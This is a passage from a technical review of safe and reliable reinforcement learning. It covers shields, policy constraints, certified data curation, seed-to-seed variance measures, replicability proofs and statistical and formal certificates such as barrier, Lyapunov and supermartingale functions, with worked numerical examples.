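Galesloot and colleagues apply the shield while they compute the new policy, using SPIBB, the method that copies the old policy wherever records are scarce. They first remove the blocked actions from the old policy and divide their probability equally among the permitted ones. SPIBB then improves on this shielded policy.

Sharing a blocked action's probability equally among the remaining actions can make a rare action much more common. In the earlier example, the old policy does nothing 50% of the time and replaces the pipe 5% of the time. If the shield blocks doing nothing, each of the three other actions gains 16.7 percentage points, and replacement rises to 21.7%. If the records contain only a few replacements, SPIBB copies that figure, so the new policy replaces pipes four times as often as the old one despite little evidence about the result. Scaling the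 remaining probabilities up in proportion, as the dissertation does, would give 10%. The guarantee of near-improvement is also relative to the shielded old policy, not the one the operator uses.

The researchers tested the method on four problems, the largest a simplified Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Shielding helped most when records were scarce. In Pacman, the average of the worst ten runs with a shield was better than the average of all runs without one, for every data set size. With plenty of records, the shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well.

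In these problems only unsafe states carry a negative reward, so a policy with a negative return must sometimes reach one. The shielded policies mostly avoided negative returns, which Galesloot and colleagues take as evidence of safety. But a policy can occasionally reach an unsafe state and still have a positive average return. Counting visits to unsafe states would have been a more direct test.

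Their guarantee also has limits. With high probability, every permitted action leaves the agent *able* to stay safe with probability at least 1 − θ, provided it then acts as safely as possible. The shield doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of disaster and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, next to a safe exit. A shield with a 20% threshold permits the action every time, because the robot could always leave next. A policy that repeats it ten times has a 65% chance of disaster. The guarantee also doesn't hold in states where no action meets the threshold, because the method then permits the safest action and any others nearly as safe.

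### Staying close to a safe policy

SPoRt limits the probability of a violation without any model of the environment. Cloete and colleagues start with a base policy that is already fairly safe, run it for many episodes, and calculate an upper limit ε_base on its chance of breaking the safety rule. They then train a task policy to earn more reward, but never let it make any action more than α times as likely as the base policy would. For an episode of T steps,

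Pr(task policy breaks the rule) ≤ ε_base · α^T

An episode's importance weight is the product of its T action ratios. The program keeps each ratio from exceeding α by replacing the task policy's action probabilities at each step with the closest ones that satisfy this limit. As a result, no unsafe episode can become more than α^T times as likely.

The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in time without touching a hazard. They ran the base policy for about 10,000 episodes, which gave a guaranteed limit of 0.9%. Because the limit grows exponentially with the episode length T, they had the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and cut the maximum episode to 21 steps. Even so, at α = 1.12 the limit rose to 10%, while the robot reached its goal only 2% faster. At an α of about 1.25, the limit reached 100%.

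Actual violations were much rarer than the formula's limit. When the researchers trained the task policy under the restriction and set α to 100, the robot was 14% faster, and 1,000 test episodes still gave an upper limit of about 2.5% on the violation rate. When they instead applied the restriction to a policy already trained without regard for safety, the same α let the robot's average path run through the hazard. The formula's limit is valid but too pessimistic to be of much use, and running the policy gave better evidence.

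For the 360-month pipeline, the formula would allow too little change to the policy to be useful. Even if the operator tolerated a tenfold increase in the guaranteed risk, α could be at most 1.0064, so the new policy could raise an action's probability from 50% to no more than 50.3%.

### Selecting safe records to learn from

The methods so far need a cost for every step, a list of unsafe states or a safe policy to start from. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses less information: comparisons of which of two short clips is safer, and yes-or-no labels for whether each of 200 recorded episodes went over its cost budget.

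A network learns from the comparisons to score states, and each recorded episode gets the average score of its states. The method keeps the episodes above a cut-off and trains a policy to imitate them. To set the cut-off, it starts with the top 15% of episodes, which will include about 30 of the 200 judged episodes. If at most four of those 30 went over budget, the method certifies that no more than 25% of the whole group is unsafe, with an error rate of 10%. It then lowers the cut-off and repeats the test until a group fails, and uses the last cut-off that passed. If even the top 15% fails, it issues no certificate and uses a cautious selection instead.

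Selecting whole episodes matters because safety often depends on a series of actions. Haroon and Fleming illustrate this with a corridor where every step offers a safe and a risky action. Suppose 20% of the records come from an expert who always acts safely and the rest from a careless operator who acts safely 70% of the time. Then 76% of the recorded actions are safe, and a policy that imitates all the records completes ten steps safely only 6% of the time, while a policy that imitates only the fully safe episodes completes them safely every time.

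The resulting policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of 15 simulated robot tasks. A rival method that was given the cost of every step did so on five, or seven with its best settings. However, the clip comparisons came from the simulator's cost function rather than from people, who would make mistakes. The comparisons also helped less than the design suggests, since a classifier trained only on 200 yes-or-no judgements did nearly as well, meeting the budget on 11 tasks.

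Only four of the 15 tasks received a certificate, and the certificate covers the training data, not the policy. In a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected episodes were over budget, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. In two other tasks, even a policy that imitated only the truly safe episodes went over budget.

Haroon and Fleming also tested the certificates by repeating the procedure with 2,000 random samples of judged episodes per setting. False certificates never made up more than the promised 10% of all attempts. But on one navigation task, where the procedure certified only 5% of the time, every certificate was false. Any guarantee that counts a refusal to certify as a success carries this risk. On a similar task where the procedure certified 65% of the time, only 7% of the certificates were false.

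The 12 tasks counted as safe also include some unsafe policies. For each task, the researchers trained five policies with different seeds and averaged their costs. In the PointCircle1 task, the average was 21, below the budget of 25. When they ran each policy for 2,000 new episodes, three had costs between 4.7 and 7.3, but the other two had 27.6 and 59.1. Nothing measured beforehand would have identified those two. The size and purity of the selected data each explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost.

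Haroon and Fleming conclude that only running a policy can reveal this kind of failure. Their 2,000-episode tests confirmed, with an error rate of 10% for each policy, that the expected cost was within budget for all five seeds in ten of the 15 tasks. But across all the tasks, about a fifth of individual episodes went over budget.

### Is a shield worth its price?

The main objection to shields is that they are only as reliable as their models. In Galesloot and colleagues' method, more records can correct a wrong probability but can't add a missing transition. If nobody knows that a cleaning device can jam and burst the pipe, the model won't include that risk, and the shield will allow cleaning as if it didn't exist. A learning agent that had seen such a burst in training would at least have recorded the harm.

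Shields can also reduce return. With few records, the shielded agents on a frozen-lake problem avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Haroon and Fleming restrict the agent differently, by selecting safe data, but this also lowered reward. When they retrained the rival method on certified data for one driving task, its cost fell from 37 to 7, well under the budget of 25, but its reward fell from 26 to 7.5. In a drone task, their own method brought the cost to zero, but the reward fell from 383 to 42.

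The alternative that needs no model is to subtract a penalty from the reward for unsafe actions, but a fixed penalty doesn't limit how often they happen. If a collision subtracts 100 from the reward and the shortcut it allows adds 150, the agent should collide every time. The designer can raise the penalty, but can't tell in advance how many collisions the agent will have under a given penalty. In the CRAX comparison, subtracting a fixed penalty kept agents within the safety limit on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level and only two at the hardest. The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty until the measured violations meet the limit, which is probably why it did so much better. But the agent has to commit violations before the method can find the right penalty, and the method controls only their average.

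Shields are therefore best suited to hazards that are few, well understood and too serious for any amount of reward to justify. The objection about models is weakest for these hazards, because an expert can check a small model line by line, and blocking a handful of actions need not reduce reward much. A budget suits frequent, minor harms, where an average is meaningful and some violations during training are tolerable. One agent can use both. On the pipeline, a shield could prevent the agent from doing nothing when a burst is likely, while a budget limits how often crews have to interrupt the gas supply. The operator should also log any transition that is impossible according to the shield's map, since even one proves the model wrong.

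## Whether training gives the same result twice

A training method that keeps agents safe on average may still fail on some attempts. Haroon and Fleming trained five policies for the same task, changing only the random seed, and two went over the cost budget. Reliability in this sense is a property of the training algorithm, not of any single policy, and means that the algorithm produces similar results each time someone runs it.

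### Three sources of variation

Returns vary for three reasons. Separate training runs produce different policies. Within one run the policy keeps changing, so stopping slightly earlier or later gives a different policy. And a finished policy earns different returns in different episodes, because chance affects what happens in each.

Suppose an engineer trains a pipeline agent with ten seeds, and the finished policies have these average returns:

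15, 55, 176, 182, 186, 190, 194, 200, 204, 208

The mean is 161, which is not close to any single run's result. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters (in practice, two runs from each end when there are ten) and averages the rest, which gives 188. This is a good estimate of what a typical run achieves, but it would still be 188 if the two failed runs had each earned −500. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst results. For the worst 20% of these runs, it is (15 + 55) / 2 = 35. If the old policy earns 44, an operator who trained only once would have had a one in ten chance of replacing it with a worse one.

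An engineer can measure variation during a run by saving the policy at regular checkpoints and testing each one. The standard deviation of the last few scores shows how steady the agent has become, and the largest fall from an earlier peak shows how much performance could be lost by stopping at a bad moment. If five checkpoints score 170, 184, 181, 96 and 186, the largest fall is 88, even though the last checkpoint has the highest score.

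*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports results for two versions of deep Q-learning, each trained with 50 seeds. Over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints, the return of a typical seed had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points, depending on the version and task. For the paper's own method, which uses a table instead of a network, the standard deviation was at most 0.6. Scoring each seed by its last checkpoint alone made the deep agents' results differ more from seed to seed, so some of the apparent difference between seeds came from when training happened to stop.

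Safety can also vary during a run. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods on a task where a humanoid robot has to obey a speed limit. All four finished within the cost budget, but three exceeded it during training, which matters if the agent trains on a real robot.

For a finished policy, CVaR is calculated over episodes. The earlier example policy, with one catastrophic loss per thousand episodes, has a better mean than the old policy, but its worst 1% of episodes average −101. The percentage matters, because the worst 10% average 89, which looks only slightly worse than the old policy's steady 100.

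Testing each policy on too few episodes makes the seeds look more different than they are:

observed variance = variance between policies + (variance between episodes) / n

where n is the number of test episodes per policy. If the policies' true averages have a standard deviation of 20 and single episodes have one of 100, five test episodes per policy give an observed standard deviation of 49. With 400 episodes each it is about 21. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) adds that when a task generates its maps at random, the score also depends on which maps the tester used. The paper separates these sources because each has its own remedy: more seeds, more maps or more test episodes.

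### From a warning to standard measures

Peter Henderson and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018). They trained an agent ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan et al., 2020) proposed separate measures for variation between runs, during a run and between episodes. For each, it measured both the ordinary spread and the risk of an unusually bad result, using conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the latter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommended the interquartile mean with a confidence interval for comparing algorithms across many tasks, which is now one of the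 most popular ways to report results.

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks towards zero as researchers add runs, even if the results still vary just as much from run to run. A paper can therefore report a very narrow interval for an algorithm that fails in one run in five.

### How much current algorithms vary

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured how much results differ between training runs. They trained each of six algorithms 100 times per task. PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC), TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 controlled simulated robots. Both versions of TD-MPC learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. Deep Q-learning (DQN) and an improved version called Rainbow played five Atari games.

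They measure spread by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a percentage of the task's range of returns. The table gives averages over tasks for the last part of training, with all scores on the same percentage scale.

| Algorithm | Training steps | Median run | 5th percentile run | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 30 | 21 | 33 |
| SAC | 1 million | 32 | 26 | 25 |
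| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 49 | 42 | 11 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| DQN | 50 million | 21 | 8 | 24 |
| Rainbow | 50 million | 72 | 61 | 21 |

For comparison, the spread was at most 5% when Tanaka and Mahmood trained ordinary image-recognition networks. Rainbow scores far higher than DQN but is only slightly more consistent.

The spread figures for the robot algorithms cover only the 21 of 48 tasks on which all four could do reasonably well, because an algorithm that always fails also has a small spread. TD-MPC, the most consistent of the four, got less than a fifth of the maximum return on 17 of the 48 tasks, even in its 95th percentile run.

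The researchers also warn against using the standard deviation to describe the spread, because the results often don't follow a bell curve. On a task where the agent has to swing up a pendulum, about 30% of PPO runs failed with returns near zero, and the range of one standard deviation around the mean excluded all of them. The same happens with the invented pipeline runs. Their standard deviation is 68, so the range is 93 to 229, which excludes both failures.

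### Why the results differ

Tanaka and Mahmood list many possible causes, including network design, chance in the environment, hardware and delays, but their experiments don't isolate any one of them. They tested one remedy, normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the networks. It generally narrowed PPO's spread or raised its returns, but it left SAC's spread about the same or made it wider.

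Deep reinforcement learning probably varies so much between runs partly because the agent generates its own data. A small difference in early weights leads to different actions and therefore different experience, which pushes the weights further apart. The unstable critics described earlier can amplify this divergence. Image recognition has no such loop, because every run learns from the same pictures.

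Offline learning also uses fixed data, and some evidence suggests that its results vary less. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) found that the success rates of offline goal-reaching agents had average variances between seeds of about 0.003 to 0.004. This is equivalent to a standard deviation of five to seven percentage points, though the paper calls the variance small. Haroon and Fleming's failed seeds were also trained offline, so fixed data don't always prevent large differences.

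A fixed seed can reproduce a run on the same software and hardware, but a minor change to either may have the same effect as a new seed. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced substantially different networks. The experiments did not involve reinforcement learning, but there is no reason to expect an agent that generates its own data to be less sensitive.

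### How many seeds are enough

Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight algorithms in their CRAX comparison with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task. They then calculated how precisely they could have measured the average final score with fewer seeds. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Additional seeds narrowed it less, and the team settled on ten.

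The steep early fall comes mostly from how the interval is calculated. The usual formula multiplies the standard deviation of the runs by 9.0 for two runs, 2.5 for three, 1.2 for five and 0.7 for ten. After that, halving the interval takes about four times as many runs. The dissertation shows only one run per method, which is too few to calculate an interval.

The tasks behind these averages differ widely. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% on two of the tasks and still around 30% on the three hardest, where agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful. Small samples can also give false confidence. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

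An operator usually wants to know how good the next policy will be, which is harder to predict than the average. If results followed a bell curve, an interval of 22% either way for the average of five runs would imply one of about 54% either way for a sixth run. Real results often include a cluster of failures, so that range may be too narrow.

### Equal returns, different behaviour

Two policies can earn the same return in different ways. One pipeline policy might recoat the pipe every five years, while another waits until corrosion is severe and saves enough on coating to pay for an occasional leak. An engineer who has studied how the first policy fails knows little about how the second one fails.

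Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a simulated running cheetah. All the agents performed well, but one run began with a small hop, another began by walking and a third went from a medium hop to a larger jump. The researchers define an algorithm's inconsistency as

average over pairs of runs and states of D( π₁(·|s), π₂(·|s) )

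where π₁ and π₂ are policies from two independent runs, and D is the KL divergence between their action probabilities. The average covers only states that the trained policies visit. An algorithm that always returned the same useless policy would have a perfect score, so the measure only makes sense alongside return.

Their remedy adjusts the bonus for randomness in soft actor-critic. In an idealised version of that algorithm, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), where α, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. If the critics of two runs differ by at most Δ in some state, then

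KL divergence between the two policies ≤ 2Δ/α

Suppose one run's critic assigns repair a value of 12 and waiting a value of 8, while another's assigns them 9 and 11, so Δ is 3. With α = 1, the first agent repairs 98% of the time and the second 12%. With α = 12, they repair 58% and 46% of the time, but they behave alike only because both now choose almost at random.

Worse, a high temperature can also lead an agent away from the true reward. In a toy problem, Hussing and colleagues trained a critic on a narrow range of actions. The agent learned correctly at a temperature of α = 0.1, but at 0.15 it tried actions outside that range and followed the critic's inflated estimates for them instead of the true reward. Their method, QED, therefore raises the temperature only in states where several critics' estimates differ, and lowers it as the estimates converge.

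QED uses the disagreement between a run's own twin critics because a single run has no access to the critics of other runs. Across 18 tasks, this disagreement early in training predicted 77% of the variation in how far separate runs' critics later differed. This shows which tasks are likely to be inconsistent, but not whether the method picks out the right states within a task. Twin critics learn from the same experience, so they may agree where independent runs would not.

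With ten seeds per task, QED reduced the KL divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude, and all three cheetahs shown began with the same wide jump. More random policies overlap more, which alone lowers the divergence, but the researchers also found that the agents' actions became more similar. The strictest setting reduced return by about 5% with MAD-SAC, a version of soft actor-critic that also trains its critic on simulated experience, and by more than 10% with a simpler version. The confidence interval for the return narrowed by up to half with MAD-SAC. With the simpler version, some runs became unstable, so the interval did not narrow.

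### Proving that two runs will agree

Replicable reinforcement learning asks for more: two runs must usually return exactly the same policy. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use this definition. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if

Pr( A(S₁; r) ≠ A(S₂; r) ) ≤ ρ

Here S₁ and S₂ are independent sets of experience from the same environment, and r is the algorithm's internal randomness, which both runs share. Two laboratories that agree on a seed but collect their own data will therefore get the same policy with probability at least 1 − ρ. The definition allows different seeds to give different policies.

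The main tool is rounding. Suppose two runs estimate the same weight as 3.14 and 3.17, and both round it to a grid with a spacing of 0.5. If the shared seed places the grid at random, the rounded weights are identical unless a boundary falls between the two estimates, which happens only 6% of the time. Rounding adds an error of up to 0.25. A fixed grid would not work, because one of its boundaries might lie at 3.15.

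Getting every weight to match becomes harder as the number of weights grows. If 100 weights each have a 6% chance of differing, all of them match only 0.2% of the time. Reducing the total chance of a mismatch to 6% on the same grid would require estimates about 100 times closer together. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so this would take about 10,000 times as much.

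For problems small enough to represent in a table, Eaton and colleagues cite work showing that replicability now requires little or no extra data. *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) finds that having to explore is not a significant barrier to replicability either, if episodes have a fixed length.

Eaton and colleagues provide the first proofs beyond tables. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear in a known set of d features. If the algorithm can sample any state and action it likes from a simulator, the amount of data their proof calls for grows with the episode length H as H²³. If the agent has to explore, the number of episodes is proportional to

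d⁵⁶H⁶² / (ε⁴⁴ρ²)

apart from a logarithmic factor, where ε is the allowed shortfall from the best return. Doubling the episode length multiplies this by about 5 × 10¹⁸. These amounts are enough for the proof to work, and practice may need far less. In a test on balancing a pole, a simplified version of the method repeatedly produced identical weights from a fraction of a standard data set.

No such guarantee covers deep networks, which learn their own features. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes the requirement by letting the algorithm return any policy from a short list, but leaves function approximation for future work. Eaton and colleagues tried rounding a deep network's action values on two Atari games, with 15 runs per method. Rounding made the agents choose the same action more often, but on Breakout, rounding alone produced agents that chose the same bad actions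 and scored poorly. Adding a penalty that keeps the network's weights small restored the score without making the agents' choices less consistent.

### Training many policies and keeping the best

Where simulation is realistic and takes little compute, it is sensible to train several policies with different seeds and keep the best. The operator deploys only one, so the failed runs may not matter. If 30% of runs fail, the chance that five in a row fail is only 0.2%.

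The winner's test score is too high, however, because the selection favours lucky scores as well as good policies. If ten policies all have a true return of 190 and each test score has a standard error of 20, the highest score will average about 221. Safety tests have the same problem. The dissertation's agent passed one by completing 50 pipeline lifetimes without a failure. A policy that fails in 5% of lifetimes has an 8% chance of passing that test, and among ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 55%.

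Testing the winner again on fresh episodes removes the bias. That is easy in a simulator, but an operator with only old records would have to set some aside for this test.

The other difficulty is that operators rarely train only once. Equipment ages, engineers correct the reward function, and the dissertation recommends retraining on recent records when conditions drift. The outcome of each retraining is partly random, so test results for the previously chosen policy are weak evidence about the new one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that these algorithms can settle on poor policies without any warning.

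Unreliable training also makes it hard to tell whether a change has helped. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward designs, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, training each with three seeds. On a measure of behavioural dependence, the accuracy design scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness design scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The faithfulness design has the higher average, but anyone who had used only the third seed would have drawn the opposite conclusion. If an algorithm's results vary this much between runs, an operator who retrains every month has to repeat all the safety tests each time.

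## Certificates for a finished policy

Once training stops, the policy is fixed, so an engineer can examine it directly instead of the training algorithm. The aim is to produce a certificate, a checkable bound on how badly the policy can behave under stated assumptions. A statistical certificate generalises from a sample of test runs. A formal certificate is a proof that covers every state in some region of a mathematical model, rather than of the real system. Both kinds apply only to one set of network weights, so retraining voids them.

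### Counting failures in test runs

The simplest statistical certificate needs no theory of learning. The engineer runs the policy n times, counts the failures, and works out the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible. The 5.8% limit for the dissertation's 50 pipeline lifetimes is an example. In general, n independent runs without a failure give the limit

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

where p is the true failure rate and δ is the accepted error rate. For 95% confidence, the limit is about 3/n.

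If some runs fail, an inequality that Tasdighi and colleagues use gives a limit:

kl(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

Here p̂ is the observed failure rate, and kl(p̂ ‖ p) = p̂ ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)) measures how poorly a true failure rate of p would explain p̂. To find the upper limit, the engineer raises p from p̂ until the two sides of the inequality are equal. Ten failures in 1,000 runs give a limit of 2.0% with 95% confidence. With no failures, the inequality reduces to the formula above.

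The same inequality works for any score between 0 and 1, so it can also certify the return. Suppose 100 test episodes have an average return of 0.80, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best. The policy's true average is then at least 0.68 with 97.5% confidence.

These limits come from running the policy itself, so they don't need the importance ratios that make bounds from another policy's records fragile. The number of runs needed also doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of sensors. But the runs have to be independent and resemble the conditions of use, so a thousand runs on a new pipe are weak evidence of how the policy will perform on an old one.

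### Certifying a forecast of the return

Test runs can also be used to fit a second network that forecasts how much return the policy will earn from each state. Tasdighi and colleagues certify a forecast of this kind in four steps:

1. They train an agent with REDQ, an actor-critic method with ten critics, and freeze its policy.
2. They run the policy for 100 episodes and record the states and rewards.
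3. They fit a network that predicts the discounted return from each recorded state.
4. They calculate an upper limit on the network's average squared error in new episodes.

A network nearly always does better on the data it learned from than on new data, so the simple inequality doesn't apply. The researchers turn to PAC-Bayes bounds, which allow for the fitting. Their forecasting network draws its weights at random each time it makes a prediction, so training produces a distribution over networks, ρ, instead of a single network. The engineer also names a prior distribution ρ₀ before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

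kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ [KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / N

where N is the number of data points and the errors lie between 0 and 1. The new term, KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀), measures how far training moved the distribution from the prior. In return for this charge, the bound holds for every ρ at once, so training can choose whichever fits best.

A large KL term can raise the limit on the true error considerably. With 100 data points, a training error of 0.05 and δ = 0.025, the limit is 0.17 if training did not change the distribution, which makes the KL term zero. It rises to 0.54 if the KL term is 50.

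A better prior reduces the charge. One option is to fit the prior on half of the data and calculate the bound on the other half. The recursive version divides the data into several portions and fits a new distribution at each stage, with the previous one as its prior. It then splits each stage's error into two parts:

error now = (error now − ½ × previous error) + ½ × previous error

The previous stage already bounded the last term. The bracketed term is the difference between two similar errors, so it varies less than either error and is easier to bound. At depth six, the portions contain 3, 4, 6, 12, 25 and 50 episodes.

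Tasdighi and colleagues tested the method on five simulated walking and running robots, with five seeds each. They measured the true error on another 100 episodes per policy. The table averages their detailed results for fully trained policies, on a scale set by the largest observed return.

| Type of bound | Error in new episodes | Certified limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior chosen without data | 0.067 | 0.155 | 0.089 |
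| Prior from half the data | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.044 |
| Recursive, depth two | 0.064 | 0.142 | 0.078 |
| Recursive, depth six | 0.054 | 0.115 | 0.061 |

The paper concludes that recursion tightens the bounds, and depth six does give tighter bounds than depth two. In these averages, however, a single split of the data gives a tighter bound than either. Recursion does better only on a separate figure for the last portion of the data, which is 0.098 at depth two and 0.081 at depth six. The humanoid, the hardest robot, had the loosest bounds. At depth six its bound was 0.244, nearly three times the measured error.

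The certificate covers the forecast's error, not the policy's return. A robot that falls over immediately in every episode has a very predictable return, so its forecast could be certified as highly accurate. The lowest error in the results, below 0.01, was for a hopping robot only a third of the way through training, probably because its returns were too small for the forecast to be far wrong. An operator who wants a guaranteed minimum return can compute one from the same 100 episodes with the simple inequality. The forecast is more useful as an alarm, since an agent whose return is much lower than predicted has probably met conditions that the tests missed.

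The limits also look too tight for 100 episodes. If the errors run from 0 to 1, then 100 independent data points with a training error of 0.05 can't give a limit below 0.17, as calculated above. The method evidently counts many states from each episode as separate data points. Tasdighi and colleagues keep only every third or fifth state to reduce the overlap, but the points still aren't independent. With their discount factor of 0.99, the return from one state includes 0.95 times the return from the state five steps later. The theorem assumes independent data, so the stated confidence of 96.5% is doubtful. Still, the limit was above the measured error in all 300 comparisons the paper reports.

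### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Test runs are a poor way to rule out very rare failures, because showing that a policy fails at most once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure. A formal certificate can rule out failure altogether if equations describe how the system responds.

Let f(x) be the state that follows x when the policy chooses the action. A barrier function B proves that the system stays safe. It has to meet three conditions:

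- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0

The system starts where B is at most zero and can never leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

A Lyapunov function V proves that the system approaches its target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step:

V(f(x)) < V(x) unless x is the target

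(Many versions require V to fall by at least a fixed amount, so that the system can't stall by taking ever smaller steps.)

As an example, let x be the gap between the liquid level in a tank and its target. Left alone, the gap grows by 20% per step. The policy subtracts 0.7x, so

f(x) = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x

The gap starts between −2 and 2, and anything beyond ±3 is unsafe. The function B(x) = x² − 4 is at most zero at every starting state and at least 5 at every unsafe one. If x² is at most 4, the next value of x² is at most 1, so B stays below zero. The Lyapunov function V(x) = x² is zero only at the target, and each step cuts it by three quarters. This algebra covers infinitely many states and an unlimited number of steps.

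A policy that held the gap at 1.9 forever would satisfy the barrier conditions without making progress toward the target. A Lyapunov function guarantees progress, but on its own it doesn't rule out unsafe states along the way. For example, if gaps between 3.5 and 4.5 were unsafe, a tank that started with a gap of 8 would pass through 4.

A certificate may also hold only in part of the state space. Suppose the pump can change the level by at most 1 per step. A gap of 2 then shrinks to 1.4, and both proofs still work. But a gap of 6 grows to 6.2, so V rises. The pump can reduce only gaps smaller than 5, so the Lyapunov proof must be restricted to that range.

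### Letting a solver find the mistakes

Nobody can write down a barrier function for a complicated policy network by inspection, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. Training penalises this second network at each sampled state where it breaks a condition. The conditions might still fail between the samples, so training alone does not prove that the certificate is valid.

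A solver searches the whole region for a state that breaks one of the certificate's conditions, and either finds one or proves that none exists. If it finds one, the researchers add that state and others near it to the training data, retrain and search again. This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

The search is feasible because the conditions involve only one step. Checking a whole episode directly would require a copy of the policy network for every step.

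*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies the loop to a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. The state is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The craft has a mass of 12 kilograms and small thrusters, and its speed limit falls as it approaches. Before attempting any proofs, the researchers simulated 4,000 flights for each of several network sizes. Nearly every network docked reliably, but safety varied widely. All the flights were safe with two layers of 64 units, but only 5% were with two layers of 32.

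Their certificate combines the two kinds of function. It requires

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state, where α is greater than β
- V falls by at least ε at each step from any undocked state where V(x) ≤ β

V starts at or below β and can only fall until the craft docks, so it never reaches α. It can't fall for ever, because the network's output has a lower limit, so the craft must eventually dock.

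The proof doesn't guarantee that the craft will dock soon. The researchers set β to 1 and ε to 0.0000001, so if V ranged from 1 down to −10, the craft could take 110 million steps. In the simulations, most of the networks needed 50 to 60 steps.

The usual training method produced a verified certificate in only one of 25 attempts, for craft that started within a 2-metre square. The researchers then fixed V by hand in the docking area and the unsafe area, which left the network less to learn. With this change, all five attempts succeeded for a 4-metre square, in 1.9 hours on average. Two of five succeeded for a 6-metre square, and none succeeded for larger squares within the 12-hour limit.

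To cover a larger area, they built a chain of controllers. The last one docks the craft from a small area, and each of the others only has to bring the craft to an area where the next can take over. A chain of five covered a 22-metre square. Building it took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage. A proof is equally valid however many attempts failed before it, although choosing the best of several attempts would weaken a statistical test.

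The loop retrains the controller along with the certificate, so the policy that passes is not the one that reinforcement learning produced. To certify a finished policy, an operator would have to freeze it and train only the certificate, which leaves the loop fewer ways to succeed.

### Using the critic as a certificate

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under the right reward, the value function that a critic estimates can itself be a certificate.

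A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. It plays the role of a Lyapunov function in systems that involve chance, where one unlucky step may raise the quantity even though it falls on average. Consider a policy that is certain to reach a target area and stay there. Give it a reward of 1 for each step inside the area and nothing elsewhere. The most it can earn is 1/(1 − γ), and the certificate is the shortfall from that maximum:

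W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(x)

Each step towards the area brings the rewards one step closer, so they lose less to discounting. V rises on average, and W falls.

The paper illustrates this with a process that starts at 100. At each step it halves and then shifts by up to 0.1 in either direction. It must settle between −1 and 1 without falling below −1, which takes seven steps. With γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100, V starts at 0.99⁷ × 100 = 93.2, and W starts at 6.8. W drops to 5.9 after one step and reaches zero when the process enters the target area.

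This reward requires the designer to know where the policy will settle. A second design, which needs only the specification, penalises steps in states that the policy must eventually leave and rewards steps in states that it must keep returning to, with a large enough ratio between the two. Both designs also cover more complicated tasks, such as visiting two places repeatedly without ever entering a third.

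Abate and colleagues tested eight tasks in a slippery maze with 400 cells, where a third of all moves slip sideways. For each task they took one policy that always succeeds and one that sometimes fails. The certificates passed for all eight successful policies and failed for all the others. PRISM, an established checking program, confirmed that the successful policies had a success probability of 100%. The success probabilities of the others ranged from 2% to 83%.

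However, these value functions were exact solutions of a set of equations, not the output of a trained critic. Abate and colleagues leave neural networks and continuous states for future work. Accuracy is likely to be the main difficulty. For a process that needs 500 steps to reach its target, W is close to 100, but the first step lowers it by only 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.007. Errors of 0.004 in the estimates of W before and after that step could hide the decrease. An engineer would still detect the problem, because the certificate has to pass a check at every state, however it was produced.

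The theorems also cover only policies that succeed with probability 1. A policy that fails once in a billion episodes gets no certificate, though Abate and colleagues cite other supermartingale methods that give a lower bound on the probability of success. The critic from ordinary training can't be used because it estimates a different reward, so the engineer has to evaluate the finished policy again under the special reward.

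### Checking a learned map of reachable states

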